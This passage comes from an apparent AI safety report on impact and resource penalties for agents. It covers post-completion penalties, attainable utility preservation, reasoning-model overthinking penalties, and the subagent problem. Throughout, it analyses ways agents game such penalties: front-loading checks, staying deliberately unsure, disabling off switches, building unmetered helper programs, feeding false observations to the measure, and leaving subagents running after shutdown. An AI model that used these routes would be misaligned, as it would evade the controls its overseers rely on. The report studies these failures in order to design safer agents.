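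A penalty with weight $\lambda = 0.01$ that ran from the start made an agent refuse a job that needed 200 units. If the same penalty begins at completion, the agent does the job and then stops at once, since even a check that halves a 1% doubt about whether the job is done adds only 0.005 and incurs a penalty of 0.01. With the later start, the designer doesn't have to estimate how much work the job will take, and can apparently set $\lambda$ as high as they like.

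### Tyler's quiescent state

The closest early proposal is from 2009, when Tyler suggested putting a machine into a "quiescent state" before switching it off. In that state, its utility depends on avoiding the actions that used to produce utility. A gold-mining machine, for example, would score by not mining. Tyler hoped that a machine already doing nothing when people switched it off would go on doing nothing. He also expected the rule to give it a reason to call off its helpers.

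One reader asked whether the new goal was the negative of the old one, which could be just as dangerous. A machine that lost a point for every paperclip might start melting them. Tyler replied that the machine has a single utility function throughout, which values shutting down gradually at some point. In the quiescent state, the machine scores by leaving the gold alone and gains nothing by getting rid of it.

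Unlike a resource penalty, Tyler's rule limits the machine's choice of actions and not the amount of resources it uses. A mining machine that is 99% sure all its drills are idle can therefore raise its score by searching for one it has forgotten. Because it never becomes completely sure, it will keep checking more than it needs to unless searching also lowers its score. Tyler's own safeguard is for people to switch such machines off regularly and inspect them.

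### Fifty sensors before the last paperclip

Tyler does not work out how a penalty on later activity would change what the agent does beforehand. The example below and the later calculations about paperclips, milk and cauldrons are original to this report.

Suppose an agent must make 100 sound paperclips and has made 99. There is a 1% chance that a hidden fault in its machine has spoiled the batch. Each sensor the agent builds uses one unit of resources and halves the remaining chance of a fault, because the agent repairs any fault it finds. The penalty weight is 0.001.

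| Plan | Doubt left | Penalty | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the last clip and stop | 0.01 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Make the last clip, then build three sensors | 0.00125 | about 0.003 | about 0.9958 |
| Build three sensors, then make the last clip | 0.00125 | 0 | 0.99875 |
| Build fifty sensors, then make the last clip | about $10^{-17}$ | 0 | almost exactly 1 |

If the agent makes the last clip before building any sensors, it then builds only three, because the penalty for a fourth would exceed its benefit. But sensors carry no penalty while the batch is one clip short, so the agent does better to build all fifty before making the last clip. The penalty therefore makes the agent do its checking earlier without reducing the amount.

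Fifty-one sensors would be better still. If the agent builds $n$ sensors before the last clip, its expected score is

$$1 - \frac{0.01}{2^n}$$

which rises with every sensor, while never making the clip scores 0. There is no best plan. An agent that repeatedly compares "finish now" with "build one more sensor, then finish" always chooses the sensor, and the owner never gets the hundredth clip. Without the penalty, the owner would at least have had the clips.

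A deadline would make the agent finish at the last safe moment. A risk of interruption would also make it finish. Suppose that each time the agent builds a sensor, there is a one in 10,000 chance that someone will switch it off before the job is done. It then builds six sensors and makes the clip, because a seventh would add only 0.00008, less than the 0.0001 risk of building it. But a powerful agent could use resources to reduce that risk, and using those resources before it finishes isn't penalised either. This could be why the agent in the discussion of *Superintelligence 12* spends so long on its armoured factory.

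### Versions for language models

Researchers have published penalties of this kind for reasoning models, which are language models that write out their working before they answer. These penalties are mainly meant to save computing. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) examined five reasoning models and found that they produced 41–52% of their reasoning tokens (the word fragments in which models write) after first reaching their final answer.

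Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APR*, penalise this tail during reinforcement learning, which scores a model's attempts and adjusts the model to make high-scoring ones more likely. Their reward is

$$R = \mathbb{I}(\text{correct}) \times (1 - \beta L_{after})$$

where $\mathbb{I}(\text{correct})$ is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $L_{after}$ is the number of reasoning tokens after that answer first appears. With $\beta$ at 0.0002, a correct answer loses a fifth of its reward for every 1,000 tokens of further checking. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) similarly reduces the credit for tokens after the first correct answer.

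In the smaller of the two models that Chang and colleagues trained, responses became 52.8% shorter, while average accuracy on five sets of maths problems rose from about 45% to 52%. The rise in accuracy doesn't mean that checking had been harmful, because the tests limited each response to 8,192 tokens and the original model often ran out of room. Of the unfinished responses examined, 23.2% already contained the correct answer.

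Front-loading has also appeared in training. Zhen, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Overthinking*, penalised the share of a response that came after the first correct answer. With only this penalty, responses shortened at first, then grew again as the model expanded its reasoning before the answer. A model that takes 1,000 tokens to reach the answer and then writes 500 more keeps two-thirds of its reward. If it adds another 1,000 tokens before the answer and still writes 500 after it, it keeps four-fifths.

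Chang and colleagues' formula counts tokens, so a model gains nothing from padding alone. Moving the same 500 tokens of checking ahead of the answer would still raise the reward from 0.9 to 1. The rebound Zhen and colleagues observed is good evidence that training can teach a model to exploit this kind of loophole, but much weaker evidence that a model would deliberately hold back an answer, since training can reinforce a habit without the model planning anything.

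Zhen and colleagues stopped the rebound by also penalising repetitive reasoning before the answer. When they made this penalty strong, accuracy fell, most on difficult problems, whereas cutting the tail to 9% of the response had barely affected it. For maths problems, then, penalising work after completion is much safer than penalising work before it. The savings depend on the task. *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems* (2026) found that models working on graph problems seldom wrote much after reaching the correct answer, so penalising the tail would save little there.

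### When finishing costs more than it gains

An agent may be unable to avoid using some resources after it finishes. Suppose its computer draws one unit of standby power a day, and each unit incurs a penalty of $\lambda = 0.001$. After 1,000 days, the penalties cancel the value of a job worth 1. If the penalties never end, the agent does better to leave the job unfinished, or to destroy its computer as it finishes. Tyler raises a similar danger, that a machine that must take no action after a certain date might destroy itself, perhaps with a nuclear bomb, to be sure of staying off.

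Chang and colleagues had to avoid a mild form of this problem. The tail in their training examples averaged about 1,400 tokens, so they kept $\beta$ below 0.0006 so that a correct answer with a typical tail still earned a positive reward. Otherwise it could have scored less than a wrong answer, which earned 0. A designer could also cap the total penalty at, for example, half the value of the job. But once the agent reached the cap, further resource use would again go unpenalised.

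If the penalty begins when the agent is confident enough, the agent can gain by staying unsure. Suppose it begins at 95% confidence and the agent is 94% sure that its clips are sound. Keeping them dry in storage will take 100 units whatever happens, which is a charge of 0.1 if the penalty applies. The agent could inspect the clips and repair any fault, but it would then be sure, and its score would be $1 - 0.1 = 0.9$. If it never looks, it expects 0.94. In general, with a doubt of $d$ and unavoidable use of $R$ units, it prefers not to look whenever

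$$\lambda R > d$$

Six out of 100 such batches would stay faulty. If the penalty instead begins when the clips are actually sound, the agent has no such reason to avoid the inspection, because skipping it doesn't affect whether the clips are sound.

Someone still has to identify when the task is done. Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, found that even an answer key is not enough, because a correct answer may first appear in an unfinished calculation or a passing guess. They therefore search from that first appearance for the earliest point at which the model, if made to conclude, gives the same answer. A penalty that began any earlier could teach a model to stop before it had finished working.

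### Charging earlier, for stock or for delay

Penalising resource use from the start would address front-loading, but it brings back the risk that the agent will refuse jobs that need many resources. A designer might compromise with a low penalty rate before completion and a high one afterwards. At a rate of 0.00001 before completion, the paperclip agent builds nine sensors and then makes the last clip. It would have built the same nine under the low rate alone, so the high rate matters only if something unexpected happens later.

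Experiments on penalising resource use from the start of a task give mixed results. In *Know When to Stop*, Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested a bonus for short correct answers, which works like a small penalty on every token. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American maths competition, the bonus reduced accuracy from 61.8% to 58.5%, and the model was less able to recover from wrong intermediate answers. On another set of problems it raised accuracy from 53.3% to 56.6%, and the average over four sets hardly changed.

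Another repair is to penalise the agent for resources it still holds at completion. If the meter counts only new supplies, the agent can fill a warehouse with batteries before it makes the last clip, then use them to run tests for years. The penalty removes that option, but it also rewards the agent for getting rid of things. At 0.001 per item, holding fifty sensors incurs a penalty of 0.05, so the agent builds them, does just as much checking with them and melts them down before making the last clip. If the penalty also covers the owner's spare steel, the agent may dump that in a river.

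The designer could exempt whatever belonged to the owner at the start and let the agent hand back the rest. This would protect the steel but still wouldn't limit the checks. Penalising everything the agent ever acquires would limit them, but the penalty would then apply from the start. Deciding what counts is also difficult. In an online discussion about an AI that runs street lamps, one participant proposed counting all the resources it directed towards its goal. Money that the AI made on the stock market would then count when the AI spent it. The participant admitted that it would be hard to define "directed towards this goal" in terms a machine could use.

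A penalty for delay works better. If the paperclip agent loses 0.001 for every hour before it finishes, and each sensor takes an hour to build, it builds three and then makes the last clip. The two penalties also complement each other in Gallow's milk example, where *Paperclips* warns of extreme checking after the delivery. Sia loses one point for every minute the customer waits. If there is a 1% chance that the milk is at the wrong house, and a thousand search robots would correct the mistake an hour sooner, they would save her 0.6 points on average. If she also loses 0.001 points for each robot she builds after a successful delivery, building the thousand would lose her 0.99 points on average, so she doesn't build them. She doesn't build them before the delivery either, because that would keep the customer waiting.

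The combination still favours an agent that can do a lot quickly. If the paperclip agent can build fifty sensors at the same time in one hour, the delay penalty is only 0.001 and the sensors remove nearly all of the 0.01 doubt, so it builds all fifty. Delay penalties can also grow without limit. An agent that expects to be stuck for 1,000 days at 0.01 a day would lose ten times the value of the job, and until it finishes, it can use any amount of resources to get unstuck.

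*Lazy AI*, a proposal for systems that finish a task and then wait for instructions, builds a delay charge into the reward. At each moment $t$ the system receives

$$R(t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the goal is complete and the system is passive} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The sooner the agent finishes, the more rewarded time it has, but having more time ahead also leads it to check more. If each check takes an hour, an agent with a 1% doubt makes six checks before going passive when it has 10,000 hours ahead, and thirteen when it has a million. The proposal lists unsolved problems, including how to define "good enough" and how to prevent tampering with the reward.

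*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) proposes a different way to make completion attractive. The AI's only final goal is to be shut down, and people put barriers in its way that they remove once it has done its tasks. If it wants to be shut down soon, and not just eventually, it has no reason to stop one step short of finishing. But it aims to get past the barriers, so, like any agent that depends on sign-off, it has an incentive to make poor work look finished.

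### Waste and aftercare

All of these designs treat resource use after completion as waste, but some of it is needed to clean up after the task. Once the broom has filled the cauldron, for example, someone should turn off the tap. If $R_{after}$ counts only what the broom itself uses, the broom is penalised slightly for turning off the tap and not at all for leaving it running. If $R_{after}$ counts all the water that flows, the broom turns off the tap, and perhaps also the water supply to the sorcerer's kitchen.

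Cleaning up raises a similar problem. If the broom's utility depends only on the cauldron, mopping the floor gains it nothing and incurs the penalty. Suppose the designer adds 0.02 to its utility for a dry floor. If mopping takes 30 units and $\lambda$ is 0.001, the penalty is 0.03, so the floor stays wet. The designer can instead make mopping part of the task, but then the penalty doesn't begin until the floor is dry, and the broom can use resources freely for longer.

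The designer can't set $\lambda$ arbitrarily high, because the broom may need to repair a leak. Suppose the cauldron must still be full tomorrow, and a leak will empty it unless the broom uses five units of resources to fix it. If $\lambda$ is 0.001, the penalty for the repair is 0.005 and the broom fixes the leak. If $\lambda$ is 0.3, the penalty is 1.5, which is more than the whole task is worth, so the broom lets the water drain away. To allow repairs, the designer could suspend the penalty whenever the cauldron isn't full. But the broom could then spill a cupful whenever it wanted to avoid the penalty, and build a wall around the cauldron before topping it up.

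An allowance is cruder but more predictable. If the first 20 units used after completion carry no penalty, the broom can turn off the tap and fix a small leak. It may use the whole allowance on checks, but the designer knows that this wastes at most 20 units. A list of permitted activities is easier to abuse, because the broom could count any number of inspections as looking for leaks.

Lee and colleagues separate useful work from waste more finely by judging the work afterwards. They divide a model's reasoning wherever the model states an answer. A stretch that ends in a correct answer earns credit, even if the model had been wrong before, but each further confirmation of the same answer earns less. A stretch that ends in a wrong answer lowers the score, and a longer stretch lowers it more. The best version averaged 59.45% on four sets of maths problems, compared with 58.13% for the same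 training without this scoring, but it did worse on the 2025 AIME.

The method needs a known correct answer, which is available when training a maths model but usually not when asking an agent to fill a cauldron. Zhen and colleagues note that an open-ended piece of writing may contain no sentence that marks the task as complete. For each kind of task, someone would have to decide when the work had met the user's need and further additions became redundant.

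## Penalising gains in power instead of resources spent

An agent can gain a lot of power while using few resources. Suppose the paperclip agent, already 99% sure that its batch is sound, guesses the password to a network of 10,000 security cameras. The guess takes a second of computing, so the resource penalty is tiny, yet the agent can now watch half a city. An agent that leaves a heater on all night uses far more energy and gains nothing. A designer who is more worried about the cameras than the heater needs to penalise something other than resource use.

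An impact penalty lowers an agent's score according to how much the agent changes the world, or its own ability to change it, relative to a baseline such as doing nothing. Arbital's article *low impact* explains why changes to the world are hard to measure sensibly. Every action slightly disturbs every atom it can ever influence, so if the penalty counts the things an action affects, all actions get the same maximum penalty and it no longer influences the agent's choice. Measuring how far the atoms move works better, but not in chaotic systems. Switching on a fan will rearrange next year's weather anyway, so causing a hurricane on purpose may add nothing to the penalty.

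In 2018 the AI safety researcher Alexander Turner proposed measuring changes in what the agent could later achieve, a method he called attainable utility preservation. A change in the weather barely affects an agent's ability to sort bolts, whereas access to 10,000 cameras makes it better at many things.

### Measuring power with goals the agent doesn't have

The designer starts by choosing some auxiliary goals, which the agent never has to pursue and which can even be random. For each one, the agent estimates $Q_i(s,a)$, the score it could expect on goal $i$ if it took action $a$ in situation $s$ and then pursued that goal as well as it could. It makes the same estimate for doing nothing at that step, written $\varnothing$. In Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), *Conservative Agency*, the penalty is the sum of the absolute differences:

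$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \left| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \right|$$

The agent divides this by the total it could attain after doing nothing, so that the units of the auxiliary scores don't matter, and subtracts the result from its reward $R$ for the real task:

$$R(s,a) - \lambda \, \frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

Suppose the paperclip agent could build a set of sensors with one unit of energy, and the designer has chosen three auxiliary goals.

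| Auxiliary goal | Score after doing nothing | Score after building sensors | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a lost tool | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Keep the room at 20°C | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Sort the bolts by size | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Total | 1.50 | 1.95 | 0.45 |

The scaled change is 0.45/1.50, or 0.3. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the penalty for building the sensors is 0.03. The sensors could add at most 0.01 to the agent's expected score, so it doesn't build them. A resource penalty of $10^{-5}$ per unit would have been only 0.00001, and the agent would have built them.

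Turner and colleagues use the example of an off switch to justify penalising an agent for becoming more capable. If an agent expects people to switch it off, after which it couldn't pursue any goal, then disabling the switch lets it keep all its abilities. That is a large gain compared with doing nothing, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. Their penalty also covers losses, so an agent that melts down the owner's last steel incurs a penalty if any of the auxiliary goals need steel.

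### What "doing nothing" means

The result depends on the baseline, and the 2019 experiments compared three baselines in gridworlds, which are small simulated grids. The agent could move in four directions or stay still, for at most 20 steps. It earned 1 for completing its task. If it caused a particular side effect, the experimenters deducted 2 from its performance, but the agent did not see this deduction. They used 30 random auxiliary goals and set $\lambda$ to 0.67. The main version of the agent had a perfect model of its world and planned nine steps ahead. It got the best outcome in all five worlds, while an agent without a penalty did so in only two.

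Using the starting state as the baseline penalises the agent for any later change, even one it didn't cause. In one world, the agent went out of its way to stop a pallet that was moving towards a person.

Comparing the present with a world in which the agent had never acted avoids this but creates a different problem. In another environment, the agent earned its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. It then put the vase back on the belt to break, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted.

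Turner and colleagues therefore compare each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the agent has rescued the vase, doing nothing leaves it safe, and putting it back in danger would count as a change.

The off switch was the hardest test. People would switch the agent off after two steps unless it disabled the switch, so the agent should have left the task unfinished. Agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch. So did an agent that learned by trial and error and looked just one step ahead, because it could still disable the switch after doing nothing for one step. If staying on for ever is worth 250 and shutdown is worth 0, the one-step comparison gives a difference of only 1.

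These experiments are good evidence that small design choices matter, but weak evidence that the method would restrain a capable agent. The experimenters picked worlds that would expose particular faults. Inaction is also easier to define on a grid than for an agent driving a car, where letting go of the wheel is not a safe default.

Other agents can also distort the baseline. *low impact* credits Armstrong with noticing that if two AIs share a task that either would finish alone, each can reason that the outcome would be the same without its own involvement. Each then calculates its impact as almost zero, however much the two change together.

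### A larger world

Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley released a set of more complex test worlds in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019). They thought impact measures needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing environments. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested the method in these worlds in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020). SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours, so a small disturbance can spread. The agent earned rewards for creating or removing certain patterns. The experimenters measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed green patterns that didn't affect its reward.

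They used a single auxiliary goal, which came from a neural network that compressed each view of the grid into one number. They compared this approach with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, trained without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of PPO's | Reward compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, few green cells | 27.8% | Higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |
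| Create patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Create patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

A much simpler penalty, applied to every cell that differed from its starting state, caused fewer side effects than attainable utility preservation in the second and third tasks. In the fourth task, where cells kept changing by themselves, the agent with the simpler penalty usually earned no reward. Measuring abilities therefore had its clearest advantage in the task where the world changed most.

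The experimenters tested the agents only in the worlds they had trained in. Using four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than using one, and the experimenters could not fully explain why. When they raised $\lambda$ far enough, the agent stopped moving. The SafeLife experiments measured damage, in the form of disturbed green cells, and did not test whether an agent that had finished its task would go on to acquire more power.

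### After the last paperclip

For the paperclip agent that has finished its batch, doing nothing has a penalty of zero. With a doubt of 0.01, no further plan can gain it more than 0.01. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the agent rejects any plan whose scaled changes add up to more than 0.1, which rules out the sensors and the city's cameras. If $\lambda$ is 0.67, as in the gridworlds, it rejects any plan whose scaled changes add up to more than about 0.015.

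But the agent can still check its work with equipment it already has. If it spends an hour looking at paperclips through its camera, it is just as able to find a lost tool afterwards as if it had stood still. If the electricity is free and looking doesn't affect any of the auxiliary goals, the penalty is zero and the agent keeps looking.

Turner proved in 2018 that if the auxiliary goals include every goal a computer could represent, an action that changes the agent's ability to achieve its own goal must also change its ability to achieve at least one other. Every useful check then carries some penalty. But the proof doesn't establish how large the penalty is, and it could shrink as fast as the benefit. In the halving example, if each check's penalty is half its benefit, the agent never stops checking. A short list of random auxiliary goals doesn't guarantee any penalty. A small resource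 penalty would fill this gap, because it applies to every check whether or not the check makes the agent more powerful.

The penalty can also discourage the agent from finishing. In the gridworlds, reaching the goal ended the run, after which the agent could no longer pursue any auxiliary goal. The scaled penalty was therefore $\lambda$, and the net reward for finishing was

$$1 - \lambda$$

With $\lambda$ above 1, the agent never finished. Arranging for an agent to be switched off when it finishes could create the same problem.

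### The tipping point

Money helps with almost any goal. A reader of the 2018 proposal objected that the agent would collect none if the penalty were too high, and as much as it could if the penalty were even slightly too low. The second case is like that of the agent with an uncapped paperclip goal under a weak resource penalty.

Suppose each dollar adds 0.002 to the main score and changes the agent's scaled abilities by 0.01. The net value of $m$ dollars is

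$$(0.002 - 0.01\lambda)\,m$$

which changes sign at $\lambda = 0.2$. At 0.21 the agent takes nothing, and at 0.19 it takes every dollar it can reach. A designer who tries to find the right setting by experiment would see a perfectly harmless agent until just before it became a dangerous one.

Turner replied that the agent's main utility has a maximum, so the benefit of more money must eventually diminish. That helps only if money loses its value for the main goal faster than for the auxiliary goals, which depends on the shapes of the utility curves, as the reader had already pointed out. If the curves flatten together, the agent still collects everything. Turner also replied that his design sets a budget for impact, measured in multiples of the impact of making one paperclip, and that the agent will never choose to exceed it. This is a firmer limit, but someone has to choose the budget.

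The objection has less force when the task is finished. The first few dollars spent on checking remove most of the remaining doubt about whether the agent has succeeded. After that, more money barely helps the paperclip agent with its own goal but would still help it sort bolts, so the penalty soon exceeds the benefit. Nothing guarantees this for an agent with an open-ended goal.

Turner later suggested starting with a penalty weight $\lambda$ so high that the agent does nothing, then lowering it slowly until the agent does something useful. Suppose a useful plan is worth 0.3 and has an impact of 1, while any catastrophic plan is worth at most 1 and has an impact of at least 10. The useful plan becomes worthwhile when $\lambda$ falls below 0.3, but a catastrophic one can't be worthwhile until $\lambda$ falls below 0.1, so the designer can safely stop anywhere in between. There is no such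 gap for collecting money, because an agent can build a fortune through a long series of small gains.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust $\lambda$ automatically while the agent works. They criticise the original method because it requires the agent to work out the best it could do on every auxiliary goal, offers no principled way to choose $\lambda$, and guarantees nothing about how often harm occurs. They replace the auxiliary goals with any set of numerical ratings, such as scores from smaller language models, and penalise an action for the difference between its ratings and those of a cautious alternative. After each action, they set

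$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

where $\ell_t$ is the harm observed, from 0 to 1, $\alpha$ is the average level of harm they are willing to accept, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. With both $\alpha$ and $\eta$ at 0.1, a harmless action lowers $\lambda$ by 0.01 and a fully harmful one raises it by 0.09.

They tested this on text adventure games in which players face moral choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, rated the possible moves, and five copies of a smaller model rated them for qualities such as honesty and fairness. In one game, the rate of avoidable violations was 21.5% without a penalty and 10.9% with a target of 10%. The average reward fell from 54 to 49, which is within the variation between runs. With a target of 5%, the rate was 6.2% and the average reward was 39.5, not far above the 35 earned by always choosing the safest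 move.

The rule gradually lowers $\lambda$ until the agent does something harmful, then raises it again, so the agent keeps returning to the point where harm begins. That is tolerable when the harm is a lie told in a game, but if an agent seizes a power station, people may not get a chance to raise $\lambda$ afterwards. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. Ratings for honesty and fairness also don't measure power, so a designer who wanted to limit power would have to add ratings that do.

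### When the job needs new abilities

An agent can't do some tasks without becoming more capable. Suppose it must build a laboratory to develop a vaccine, and the laboratory would double its total score on the auxiliary goals. The scaled change is 1, so at $\lambda = 0.1$ the penalty is 0.1, and a vaccine worth 1 justifies it. Once the vaccine is ready and the agent is 99% sure it works, a second laboratory of the same kind could add at most 0.01 in expected value, which is less than the penalty, so the agent doesn't build one. The same penalty weight can therefore allow large changes that the task requires and prevent them when they would only allow extra checking.

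The agent can, however, go on testing the vaccine in the first laboratory indefinitely, because it has already incurred the penalty for building it and using it doesn't add to the agent's abilities. Dismantling the laboratory would also be penalised, as a loss of ability. A designer who wants the agent to give up its new powers afterwards would have to make that part of the task.

A successful task also has consequences that people want. In Arbital's example, an AI that cures cancer raises the world's population and lowers hospitals' incomes. If the AI tries to minimise every change to the world, it might kill enough people to keep the death rate where it was. But exempting all the consequences of a finished task would permit too much. An AI told to paint cars pink could use self-replicating nanomachines as paint, and their further spread would be exempt too. *low impact* concludes that separating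 the acceptable consequences from the others is difficult, though perhaps not impossible, without relying on human values, which an impact penalty is supposed to make unnecessary. Measuring the agent's abilities reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since having more healthy people in the world may also change what the agent can do.

### The twentieth decimal place

Low impact limits how much an agent changes, whereas mild optimisation limits how hard it searches for the best plan. An agent can have either property without the other. According to *Mild optimization*, a low-impact agent asked to paint one car pink might still try as hard as possible to reduce its impact. Such an agent would choose a bizarre way of painting the car with a penalty of 0.0299999 over an ordinary way with a penalty of 0.0300000, if both were equally likely to succeed.

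This matters because a very strange plan may get the lowest score on an imperfect measure. *low impact* describes an AI that edits its programmers' minds so that they behave as though it had done nothing, and another that spreads across galaxies to keep everything as it would otherwise have been. A brief search would probably miss such plans, but an exhaustive one would find them.

Turner identified similar tricks against his own measure. An agent might build a device that feeds it false observations, chosen to keep its attainable scores on the auxiliary goals unchanged while it pursues its real goal freely. It might also delay the effects of its actions until after the period the penalty covers. He proposed penalising any action that doesn't make the real goal more attainable than doing nothing would, which should rule out steps taken only to reduce the penalty. Extra checks on finished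 work would pass this test because they make success more likely.

An impact penalty with no upper limit can lead to over-verification for the same reason that squared-error goals can. *low impact* recalls that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, was horrified by a proposed penalty written as a fraction whose denominator could approach zero. An agent with that penalty would have spent all its effort on reducing tiny probabilities of huge penalties. Turner's step-by-step baseline avoids this once the work is finished, because doing nothing then carries no penalty, whatever happened earlier.

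Mild optimisation doesn't guarantee low impact either. A mild optimiser takes a plan that is good enough and easy to find, and releasing self-replicating painting machines might be such a plan. *Mild optimization* therefore recommends combining mild optimisation and low impact with a small goal that the agent can clearly achieve.

Turner suggested that the combination might arise by itself, though he called this heavy speculation and said he didn't know how to analyse it. Searching very hard for a plan with less impact uses energy, which is itself an impact, so the agent might choose to search less hard. His reasoning resembles Kinniment's argument about agents penalised for their own thinking, and it fails in the same way if the agent finds a loophole.

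## Helpers, successors and what counts as being off

Each penalty described so far applies to a single agent. If the penalty counts only that agent's own resource use, the agent can avoid it by handing the work to a subagent, which is another system that it builds or directs to act on its behalf. The agent can then stop while the subagent carries on without a penalty.

Armstrong's *The subagent problem is really hard* (2015) describes an AI that must achieve a goal with a limited number of computer cycles, but can use a few of them to create a subagent with the same goal and no limit. Limits on energy fail in the same way, and a satisficer can hand its task to a maximiser. The AI has no motive to shut the subagent down, even if it is motivated to shut itself down.

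### A helper for three units

With a penalty of $10^{-5}$ per unit, the paperclip agent in the halving example makes nine checks, and the total penalty and the agent's remaining doubt together lower its score by about 0.00011.

Now suppose the agent can use three units to write a small program that runs on office computers the meter doesn't cover, and keeps testing the clips and repairing any bad ones. The program soon removes almost all the doubt, so the agent loses only the 0.00003 penalty for writing it. The agent writes the program and stops. The meter records only the three units, even though the office computers may run all year.

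| Penalty weight per unit | Score lost by checking alone | Score lost by building the helper |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-5}$ | 0.00011 | 0.00003 |
| $10^{-3}$ | 0.00425 | 0.003 |
| $10^{-2}$ | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Raising the penalty weight from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-3}$ makes the helper about sixteen times more attractive, because it increases the penalty on the agent's own checks. At $10^{-2}$, the agent would leave its doubt unresolved rather than use three units, but it would still build a helper that took half a unit.

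A penalty on gaining power can have the same gap. Turner's version measures what the agent itself could achieve, so a helper that ignores the agent's later orders may barely change the measurement, however powerful it becomes. Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures* examines several ways around such penalties.

A reader of Armstrong's 2015 post objected that people are very capable but can't build minds that share their goals, and suggested that designers might limit an AI in a similar way by denying it access to its own source code. The reply was that this adds another safeguard that can fail, since a world that has built one AI will contain plenty of tools for building others. The paperclip agent's helper doesn't need to be a mind, because a program that repeats a test is enough.

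### What belongs to the machine

Tyler's discussion of how to stop a superintelligence begins with what counts as part of the machine. People usually think of themselves as ending at their skin, but a machine can build other machines and hire contractors. Tyler imagines telling it to turn itself off and then facing an army of its "minions and hired help", all still trying to finish the job. He thinks the machine may gather such an army to become more powerful and to protect the work if somebody attacks its centre of operations.

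Even if designers can say which parts belong to the machine, they still have to define "off" for those parts. A ban on "positive actions" after a certain date requires a definition of that term, and a machine that destroys itself to comply can't be used again. Tyler's dilemma about deadlines also applies to helpers, because a machine that cares about the time after shutdown has a reason to leave helpers behind to manage that period.

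To address the identity problem, he proposes making the machine count the machines it builds as part of itself and switch them off when it switches itself off. It should keep track of independent contractors and tell them to stop, but not switch them off. The quiescent state is meant to support this, and he accepts that specifying the off state will be laborious for designers.

This remedy works for the paperclip agent. If the office program's checks incur the same penalty as the agent's own, the agent and the program together make no more than nine checks, and the program isn't worth writing.

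The remedy depends on drawing the agent's boundary in the right place, though. If an agent counts too much as part of itself, it may switch off the burglar alarm it installed in the owner's warehouse. Goldstein and his co-author Pamela Robinson mention a far worse case, in which an AI that wants to be off believes it is identical with all its copies and anything similar. It might try to destroy the world to make sure every part of itself was off.

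### Why definitions of a subagent fail

Armstrong considers it almost impossible to define a subagent. He asks whether the term covers a corporation, an employee, or a thousand pieces of code that sit on different computers and occasionally communicate. A pile of rocks with water running through it might be a work of art or a slow computer. An idea that spreads through the population could turn everyone into the AI's subagents.

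The best definition of a subagent Armstrong had found was a reactive intelligence that can plan. Such an agent can be detected by how it responds to events. A meteor heading for Earth should have a large effect on the future, but if a capable agent is present, it will divert the meteor and the effect will be small. An AI could evade this definition by programming its subagents not to react in the way it describes. Armstrong also imagines an alien on an asteroid that will reorganise the solar system only if it detects no subagent on Earth. The absence of a subagent would then have the large effect, so the test would give the wrong answer.

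His follow-up, *Tackling the subagent problem* (2016), argues that any imperfect definition of a subagent gives the AI a reason to build one that falls just outside it. One rule he considers is that the AI's influence must end if the AI stops, so that nobody else can continue its work. This gives the AI a reason to build powerful subagents that can do whatever it wants while it exists, but will carefully undo their own influence if somebody destroys it.

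Armstrong also tries to measure how much thinking a helper does. In his example, an AI called Clippy wants a paperclip that lies behind one of a hundred doors, and opening any door seals the rest for ever. Before it goes to sleep, Clippy can program a robot to open a door. A few seconds later, an announcement will say where the paperclip is. A robot that picks a door at random succeeds 1% of the time, whereas one that understands the announcement always succeeds. The difference shows that the second robot processes information.

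Armstrong then adds a guard. The robot could kill the guard with a neutron bomb without looking, aim a cannon at him, or talk him into leaving, and each method needs more thought than the one before. This suggests that limiting how much a helper can think would make the AI less safe, because it would give the AI a reason to choose the bomb. Armstrong expected the approach to fail without some further idea.

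Armstrong is more hopeful about limiting what subagents can do. If an AI can only output one of a few approved answers, it can't easily build anything, though it also can't do much work. Rewarding it for leaving no detectable trace of its existence would cover subagents, since a subagent is itself a trace, and Armstrong calls this probably the most promising approach. The paperclip agent's designer would have to exempt the paperclips, and an exemption for things the task requires is hard to word safely. An impact penalty can limit a subagent's influence without forbidding its creation, but the subagent could then exploit any loophole in the penalty.

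Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, handles successors with a list instead of a definition. An agent is corrigible if it has no incentive to prevent people from changing its goal or shutting it down through approved channels. Hudson subtracts a penalty from the value of any action on a known list of actions that create incorrigible agents:

$$Q(s,a) - \delta_P \, \mathbb{I}(a \in A_{bad})$$

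Here $Q(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ in situation $s$, $A_{bad}$ is the list, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 for actions on the list and 0 otherwise. The penalty $\delta_P$ is larger than the gap between the best and worst values the agent could reach, so no action on the list is ever worthwhile. Hudson proves that the design passes corrigibility on from one generation of agents to the next, but leaves a full definition of the list for later work. For the near future, he suggests including any action that trains a neural network on an incorrigible goal. That rule would not cover the paperclip agent's office program or a hired employee.

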